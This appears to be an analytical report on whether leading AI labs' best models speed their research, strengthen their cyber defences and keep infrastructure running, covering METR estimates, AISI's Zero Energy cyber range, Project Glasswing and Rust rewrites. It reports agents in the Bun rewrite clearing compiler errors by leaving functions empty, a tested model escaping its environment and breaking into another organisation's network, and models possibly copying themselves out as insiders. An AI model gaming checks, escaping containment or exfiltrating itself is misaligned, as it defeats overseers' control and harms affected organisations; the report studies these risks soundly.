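Anthropic's statements had been more cautious. In its public risk report that August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

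The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has published more figures than Anthropic about how its researchers use AI, but has not had a comparable outside assessment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured how long *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) ran in its research organisation. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

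The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. OpenAI pays only the cost of running the machines, while a startup working the same way with OpenAI's models would pay the customer price. Zach Mink makes a similar point in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, arguing that large budgets for running models matter as well as early access to them.

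eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI's figure adds up the running time of agents that work at the same time, including those that other agents start. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's research goes 3.1 or 4.1 times as fast as it would with people alone. If a researcher asks four agents to fix the same bug in different ways, and each runs for six hours, OpenAI would count 24 agent-hours, or three workdays, even if only one succeeds. A good engineer might have fixed the bug in an afternoon.

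Agents can also finish a job quickly but leave the researcher waiting for something else. If an agent writes the code for an experiment in ten minutes instead of a day, but the experiment then runs for a week, the researcher gets the answer only about a day sooner. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and says that computing power also limits progress.

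Some of its other figures measure research more directly. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents can't account for the whole increase. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels. Several teams that held office hours to troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. These declines are modest evidence that agents are removing a real delay in research.

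Researchers still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. An agent that needs correcting every few hours can still save a lot of work, but someone has to notice its mistakes.

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it has reached that goal and is now aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such an intern-level system makes its supervisors more productive, so a lab's gain depends partly on how good its supervisors are.

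### Labour, computing power and the dispute over credit

To make progress on AI software, a lab needs people or agents to think of ideas and write code, and chips to test whether the ideas work. Greenblatt proposed a simple formula for how the two combine:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here "progress" is the rate at which the lab's software improves, "labour" includes work by people and AI, and "compute" is the computing power used for research. If AI makes labour four times as productive and the lab adds no chips, progress is about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). If the lab quadruples its research compute and labour stays the same, progress is about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45). If both happen, progress is four times as fast.

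In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt set a demanding standard for saying that AI had quadrupled a company's labour. The company would have to be equally happy with its AI or with no AI and technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time.

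Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates. In March 2026, 130 of them answered a survey about Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was that it multiplied their output by four, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thinks the real gain was a bit lower, and called the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

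Cotra nevertheless argues that the speed-up in labour must be large if METR is right. Labs make progress by training on more chips as well as by improving software, so to double overall progress through software alone, a lab would have to improve its software perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, labour would then have to be four to nine times as productive. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labour would have to be about ten times as productive in late 2026. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The similarity of the two figures isn't strong confirmation, because Cotra's estimate is very uncertain and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

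In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli objects that this account leaves out the extra computing power researchers receive. If each researcher can write and test four times as many ideas, a sensible company gives them about four times as much computing power for the tests. Tadepalli concludes that, once this increase is counted, AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

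In Greenblatt's formula, when labour and compute grow by the same factor, 55% of the growth in progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from labour and 45% from compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI, which leaves 44% for AI and 36% for research compute. METR does not credit the other 20% to AI.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a lab could also expand the computing power it uses for experiments without spending more on its main training runs. Some of METR's interviews fit Tadepalli's account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, quotes one researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

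Tadepalli infers the fourfold increase in chips from what Anthropic had reason to do, and this is the weakest point in the argument. If extra chips were expensive or hard to get, the company would have added fewer and AI would deserve more of the credit. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share gets back to 80% only if the cost of additional computing power rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. Figures for research compute would help settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation, but a single snapshot can't show how fast research compute grew over the year.

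The weights in the formula are also open to dispute. If labour had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.55, AI would get nearly all the credit that METR gave it. Tadepalli defends the lower weight by arguing that companies should spend on labour and compute roughly in proportion to what each contributes, and that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. Epoch AI could not separate staff costs in its breakdown of Anthropic's spending, so this check is harder to apply to Anthropic.

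Both sides can be partly right, because the extra chips and the AI were useful together. Anthropic's researchers might have needed AI to have enough ideas ready to test on four times as many chips, and they needed the chips to avoid a long queue of untested ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, a rival with a model as good as Anthropic's but no extra chips would get a 2.1-fold speed-up rather than a fourfold one.

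OpenAI's records show that a lab can readily move chips from one use to another. In August the company restricted work on Astra, its best model, to more secure systems, and researchers lost access to it for some work. The computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving capacity to other models.

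The dispute also affects the simple gap model, in which k is the fraction by which each point of capability speeds up research. Suppose AI gave researchers no help before the autumn of 2025, when the best public score was about 20 points lower. If AI has since made research 1.8 times as fast, as METR's figures imply, k is 0.04. With underlying progress of 14 points a year, a gap would then double in about 15 months if nothing spread to the follower. If AI's share is only 44%, k is about 0.022 and the doubling takes about 27 months. The feedback is strong enough to matter in both cases, but too slow for a lab that is slightly ahead to leave the others far behind within a few months.

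### Whether models can choose good research

An agent that can run any experiment still wastes computing power if it chooses bad experiments. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. OpenAI similarly found that its agents' output grew in every category of research between January and August 2026, but that high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total.

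Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this judgement in *TasteVal*, which gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so differences in programming skill had little effect. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, meaning it needed less than half as much experimental compute to do as well. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

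This makes it harder to separate the model from the chips. A lab whose model chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently gets as much from its research compute as it would from 2.3 times as many chips. By Greenblatt's formula, that alone would speed up progress by about 45%. A developer with few chips would value such a model most, and the public could use Opus 5.5.

Eight tasks are a small sample, and in each one somebody had already decided what the research should achieve. Epoch AI's test of six recent models on its staff's own tasks came closer to covering a whole job. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

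In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This bias is a problem for a lab that wants to automate its research, because a model that overrates its own work is unreliable at choosing which of many results deserve a large training run.

The two results are compatible. In *TasteVal*, a model gets clear feedback after each experiment and can use it to choose the next one. Epoch's staff wanted an original and well-chosen finding, and a model can't easily check whether it has one. Much of the work of improving AI resembles the tasks in *TasteVal*, because researchers can measure whether a training method raises a score. This helps explain how Anthropic's progress could double even though its models are still poor at choosing goals.

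### Results in mathematics and biology

Scientific results give outsiders another way to judge internal models, because other people were often working on the same problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them with very little human guidance.

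No outsider could have used that model, and no one had published the same answers. But the result doesn't show how much the unreleased model added, because OpenAI could also afford to try thousands of problems at once, which an ordinary mathematics department could not. A fair comparison would give the best public model the same 4,000 problems and the same computing power. If the public model solved 300, most of the advantage would have come from the budget.

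The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is better evidence that the model made a difference. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for so long that a lack of effort or interest can't explain why outsiders hadn't succeeded. But the in-house version of Claude worked with one of Anthropic's mathematicians, and nobody knows whether that mathematician could have succeeded with a public model and a few more months.

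Outsiders did succeed in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system scientists adapted for gene editing. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

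A team in Copenhagen had already found something very similar but had not yet published it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as work the team had shared with Claude. This raises the suspicion that Claude learned of the finding from them. Anthropic told the New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

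If Mestre is right about the guidance, Anthropic's biologists deserve more of the credit for the discovery and the model deserves less. Either way, a university group without an internal model made the same discovery first. Anthropic's advantage was speed and the number of databases that 950 agents could search in a day. Anyone who could pay for enough copies of a public model would have some of that advantage.

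A lab mostly loses its lead in a subject once it publishes a discovery. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of OpenAI's mathematics papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, so other mathematicians can safely build on those papers. But a lab can use a better training method for months without telling anyone, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that it has such methods.

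### Whether rivals with public models gain as much

Researchers at METR tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research and found that these models were also improving quickly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). How much a rival loses by using a public model therefore depends on how much more the newest internal model would help.

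Nobody has measured this directly, but estimates by Anthropic's staff allow a rough calculation. The staff said AI multiplied their output by four in March and by about twelve in the autumn. If the increase was steady, a model three months older than the autumn one would multiply it by about eight. Anthropic's internal models were probably two to four months ahead of its public ones, so eight is a reasonable guess for a rival that buys the public model. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to developers with equally good staff.

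| Rival's model | Rival's research compute | Rival's pace compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | Same | 100% |
| Public, three months older | Same | 80% |
| Same as the leader's | One tenth | 35% |
| Public, three months older | One tenth | 28% |

Staff estimates are probably too high, but if both are too high by the same factor, the percentages don't change. On these assumptions, a lack of chips is a much bigger handicap than an older model. A tenth of the leader's computing power is realistic for many rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

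The calculation leaves out several things that make a public model less useful than an internal one. Its safeguards can block some AI research. A rival pays full price for tokens, so its researchers may use fewer than OpenAI's do. The rival's engineers also have to connect the model to their own code and chips, whereas a lab can train its own model on its private code and records of its past experiments.

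The formula also treats all researchers as equally good, which is hard to defend while agents still depend on people to choose their goals. A strong team gets more from the same model because it asks for better experiments and notices sooner when an agent goes wrong. METR's interviews and OpenAI's figures both show people doing this work, but neither provides a way to compare staff across companies. When companies have similar models and numbers of chips, differences in their research speed probably come from their staff.

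METR's estimate for all developers comes closest to a direct test. If the normal rate is 14 index points a year, and Anthropic sped up by 1.9 times and the industry by 1.4, Anthropic gained about seven more points over the year than it would have at the industry's pace. That would suggest its models helped it more than public or rival models helped everyone else. But GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 within days of its release, so Anthropic's public models have not pulled away from OpenAI's. OpenAI also has strong internal models, so its result is weak evidence about a company that has to buy them.

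Open-weight developers provide better evidence on that point. At 28% of the leader's pace, a developer would fall more than eight months further behind every year, but the best open-weight models have stayed several months behind throughout 2026. Their developers may have more research compute than their budgets suggest, but ideas and model outputs spreading from the leaders probably make up much of the difference. A leading lab's own models do seem to speed up its research, but so far not by enough to outpace developers who can learn from the products it sells.

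## Whether the best model makes its owner harder to attack

Even a temporary lead can have lasting value in security, whereas a research lead is worth most if it keeps growing. The owner of the best model can repair flaws in its own code before attackers have an equally capable model. It can also check the open-source software it depends on, and Anthropic has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts.

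### What three months or a year is worth

Suppose a company's new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the company's software, and its staff can check and repair 100 a month. When attackers later get an equal model, each flaw still open gives them a 0.5% chance of a damaging break-in. These numbers are invented, but they show how the value of a head start depends on its length.

| Head start | Flaws left | Chance of at least one damaging break-in |
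|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99% |
| 3 months | 700 | 97% |
| 6 months | 400 | 87% |
| 9 months | 100 | 39% |
| 12 months | 0 | 0% |

A three-month head start hardly helps, because 700 flaws remain and an attacker needs only one way in. A company can do better by first repairing the flaws that attackers can reach most easily, or by adding staff. With 200 repairs a month, it would fix as many flaws in three months as it does in six months in the table.

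The zero in the last row is too optimistic, because the race starts again with new code and with each new model.

The time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit has also fallen, from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies. If attackers get an equally capable tool before a company has finished its repairs, the company can no longer expect to have months to finish them.

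### The Zero Energy test

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which testers try out attacks and defences. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small and weakly defended company. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find, according to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

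The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has separate sections for office work, administration and research, and administrators must use a dedicated workstation. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a username or password, and was told only to obtain the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator.

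| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI took five months to build the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The models did original security research to get in and built or repaired their own tools.

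AISI's attack results also matter for defence. Specialists designed and checked this network and still left ways in. A company with GPT-6.2 Astra could attack its own network for a few hundred dollars, close the route the model took, and try again.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons a real attack might be harder. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. No people or AI systems were watching for intruders, and in 15 hours a security team might well have noticed one. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the patches released from September on. A mistake in the router's settings let the models appear to be inside the network, so they could reach protected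 servers without first breaking into the outer machines.

Other limits may have made the test understate what the models could do against a real company. A human guide, better tools or a bigger budget could have improved their results. Unlike most real companies, the simulated company also had no real users to trick and no forgotten old machines. On the other hand, most companies rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy didn't include.

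These limits make it hard to say how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against a real company. They matter less for comparing the two models, because GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same range and never solved it.

### Why a new generation matters more than a small lead

Breaking into a network takes many steps, and one failure can end the attack. The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time and couldn't retry any would complete the attack in 3% of its attempts. At 97% per step it would complete 38%, and at 99% it would complete 72%. Real models can retry some steps, but a modest gain in reliability per step can still make a model that almost always fails succeed regularly.

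In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the same two generations by having them attack real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%. These gains are large, but on Zero Energy the same change of model raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

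Compared with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra mostly saved money and time. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 23 median runs with the older model and 59 with the newer one. A rival that is slightly behind can therefore get the same result by spending more, but one that is a generation behind may be unable to get it at any price. If a company had tested a network like Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have found no way in and might have felt safe until GPT-6 Astra arrived a few months later.

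A lead of a few months therefore matters most if a new generation of models is released during that time. The leading labs probably don't keep such an advantage over one another for long, since their public models are close in general ability. But AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it hasn't shown whether Anthropic's or Google's best models can also solve the range.

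### What Glasswing found

Project Glasswing shows how a new model can help defenders. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model had a lower rate of false alarms than human testers.

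Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. This is nearly a direct comparison of a restricted model with a public one, but the two Firefox versions contained different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

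Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. People, mostly at six outside security firms, then checked some of the suspected flaws.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| All suspected flaws | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Only 165 of the 1,752 reports checked were false alarms. Another 493 described real flaws that were less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic assumes the unchecked reports are similar and so expects nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be real and serious. That figure would be too high if the checkers started with the most convincing reports.

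Some of the flaws were clearly important. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake bank website. According to Anthropic's April announcement, it also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

Critics doubt that the rest are as good. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, describes a group of findings that included three false positives, one bug that wasn't a vulnerability, and one confirmed vulnerability. It also points out that a flaw may be in code an attacker can't reach, or that the maintainers may already know about it. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data", partly because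 maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing them. But without those details, outsiders in May had to take most of the figures on trust. The 1,752 findings that people had checked are much better evidence than the headline count of 10,000.

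### How much of this needed Mythos

Schneier's other objection was that defenders didn't need Anthropic's model. The Schneier on Security post *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* noted that AISI had found Mythos comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available. It also noted that Aisle had reproduced some of Anthropic's published results with small, cheap models.

AISI's tests partly support the first point. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. In the simulation The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and an early version of Mythos Preview each succeeded three times out of ten. A newer version of Mythos Preview managed it six times out of ten, according to *Claude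 Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Aisle's test is weaker evidence than Schneier's summary suggests. Aisle gave its eight models the single function that contained the FreeBSD flaw. It also told them that the function handled network data and which value an attacker could control, as Stanislav Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. With that help, even a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens found the flaw.

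The models also got help with the exploit. Aisle told them which of FreeBSD's defences were missing, and they correctly explained how an attacker could take advantage. They then had to fit more than 1,000 bytes of attack code into a space of about 304. Mythos had solved this by splitting the code across 15 messages. None of Aisle's models proposed this, though several suggested other methods, which Aisle didn't test.

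Aisle found a more serious weakness when it gave six models the repaired version of the function. Three reported a vulnerability in every run, and only one was right every time. In a real search of a program with 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model that flags every function will find the flaw but also raise 9,999 false alarms.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder to spot, even in isolated code. One small model worked out the whole attack and proposed nearly the same repair as the maintainers, but another labeled the code "robust". In a separate attempt by the company Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time, according to The Decoder.

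Fort accepts that the experiments don't show small models finding and exploiting such flaws on their own, but argues that the surrounding system matters more than the model. A good system picks out the code worth reading, runs cheap models over all of it and filters out false alarms. Aisle later described a simple system of this kind that reproduced one of Mythos's findings without anyone pointing it to the right code.

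The flaws Aisle has discovered itself are better evidence than its reproduction of Anthropic's results. Since mid-2025 it has found 15 officially registered flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and more than 180 across over 30 projects. It used models from several companies, and Anthropic's weren't consistently the best. Aisle sells this service, so it has an interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model, but the maintainers accepted the flaws as real. Mixing models can also save money, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

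Anthropic wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were worse at exploiting them. A defender can often repair a flaw without the working exploit that an attacker needs, so the best model's advantage in exploitation is less useful to an owner that only wants to protect itself. Such an owner needs the best model mainly to find the hard flaws that other tools miss.

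### How soon followers had similar tools

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how quickly an open-weight developer can catch up in hacking. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. If that is also true of Kimi, a developer can't remove much of the ability without making the model worse at ordinary work.

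Kimi matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so Glasswing's first members had about seven months before anyone could download a similar tool. Members who joined in June had five months, and companies that got Mythos 5 through Claude Security in August had about three. Under the invented figures above, three months would have left most of those companies' flaws unfixed.

On a narrower problem, an outside firm broke a record before the leading labs did. RSA is a widely used form of encryption that an attacker can break by splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers measure progress on a public list of such numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's coding agent, Devin, to factor an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number, according to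 PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The second number takes about two and a half times as much computing to factor as the first, by the usual formula for the best factoring method. In both cases, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, then used otherwise idle machines. Neither case required new mathematics, so good engineering and spare chips were probably more important than having the strongest model. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. A website can protect itself by switching to a longer key, which doesn't require AI.

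Most attackers don't yet seem to use anything close to the best models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that discoveries of new flaws had surged by early November, with Linux kernel maintainers patching more than 1,000 in a month, but British officials had seen no matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited weaknesses that were already known, combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

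A company can defend itself against these attacks by installing updates promptly and using good passwords. The best model would give its owner more protection against attackers who look for unknown flaws, such as foreign intelligence services, which leading labs have particular reason to worry about.

### Why the owner is a richer target

A stronger model is more valuable to a thief, who could use it against people who thought they had months to prepare. A lab that searches other people's software for flaws also builds up a list of them, which an intruder could use without the model. In May, Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about 827 confirmed flaws that it estimated to be of high or critical severity.

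In 2024 the research organisation RAND set out five security levels for protecting model parameters. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations |
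| SL5 | The best of those organisations, in most of their top-priority operations |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading labs at roughly SL3, so a determined foreign government could probably steal a model from them. This is an outside judgement made before GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had by then taken some steps towards SL4. It let only approved programs run on certain machines, and it limited how fast data could leave its network. Because model files are so big, the speed limit slows theft. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte file would take more than three weeks, and the lab might notice in that time. SL4 requires hardware to enforce such a limit, but Anthropic enforced it at the network level.

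Anthropic had the world's best flaw-finding model in spring 2026, but the model didn't prevent three security lapses that had little to do with sophisticated hacking. In March, wrong settings in a publishing system revealed information about the model, Mythos Preview, before the company had announced it. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Then, on the day Glasswing launched, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't get its parameters.

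Labs also face danger from their own models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In the most serious case, a model tested in July found new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts many open-weight models. Booz Allen sells cyber services to governments and benefits from alarm about such events. Still, a lab that tests a stronger model takes on a risk that its customers and rivals don't.

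An internal model could also act as an insider, for example by copying itself out of the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore argues that labs should give their riskiest internal models, including those without safeguards and those deliberately trained to misbehave, more protection than their public ones. OpenAI's safety policy already requires extra security during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking, and AISI's results support that rating for both Astra models.

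### What stricter security would cost

A leading lab benefits from its best model by letting many employees and agents use it, but each of them gives a thief another possible way to steal it. Under strict security rules, researchers might have to wait for approval before running an experiment and could discuss their results with fewer colleagues. Those who study a model's inner workings might be unable to export their data because it could reveal too much about the parameters. The lab would also have to check or replace a lot of outside software, and new in-house programs may contain more undiscovered flaws than popular ones that thousands of people have tested.

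The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how much of this is necessary. Some thought SL3 measures could hold off any attacker, while others doubted that any system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

After OpenAI restricted Astra in August, researchers moved most of the lost computing work to other models, which suggests that the setback can be moderate, at least for a while. But this measures chip use, and a lab may learn less about its next model from a week of experiments on a weaker one.

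Even a moderate slowdown from security measures could matter in a close race. By the rough estimate in the previous section, a rival with equal staff and chips but an older, public model does research at about 80% of the leader's pace. If strict security slowed the leader's research by a fifth and the rival took no such precautions, the leader would lose its whole advantage in research speed. A lab therefore has a reason to put off these measures until its competitors adopt them too.

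## Whether the best model keeps infrastructure running

A bad update or a power cut can take a company offline even if it keeps out every attacker. A strong model could make such failures rarer by repairing flaws, translating old code into safer programming languages and testing changes before they go live. When something breaks, the model could read the logs and the code to find the cause. The best public evidence is on translation, because two large projects in 2026 allow a comparison. There is much less public evidence on how well models diagnose faults in running systems.

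### Two rewrites in Rust

Many crashes come from mistakes with memory. A program has to give back each piece of memory it borrows exactly once. If it fails to give memory back, the machine's memory slowly fills up, and if it keeps using memory it has given back, it may crash or let an attacker in. Languages such as C and Zig leave this to the programmer. Rust gives most memory back automatically, and its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that would use the memory afterwards.

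Companies still rarely changed programming languages, because their programmers kept adding features to the old version during the rewrite. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years.

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works there. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that much of the rewrite used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

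Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then set up to 64 copies of the model to work on all 1,448. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others, which saw only the changes, looked for mistakes. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. At one point they removed errors by leaving functions empty, until Sumner changed the instructions. Finally, the code had to pass Bun's existing tests, more than 60,000 on Linux, which didn't depend on the language Bun was written in.

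The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team then repaired. Most of the new bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. The new version could also restore its connections after a machine paused and restarted, which the database company Prisma had found the old Bun couldn't do.

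GitHub, which Microsoft owns, used Copilot to translate the software that runs its Copilot coding agent into Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. Toub led the work, while teammates reviewed it and connected the new code to other products.

| | Bun | GitHub Copilot |
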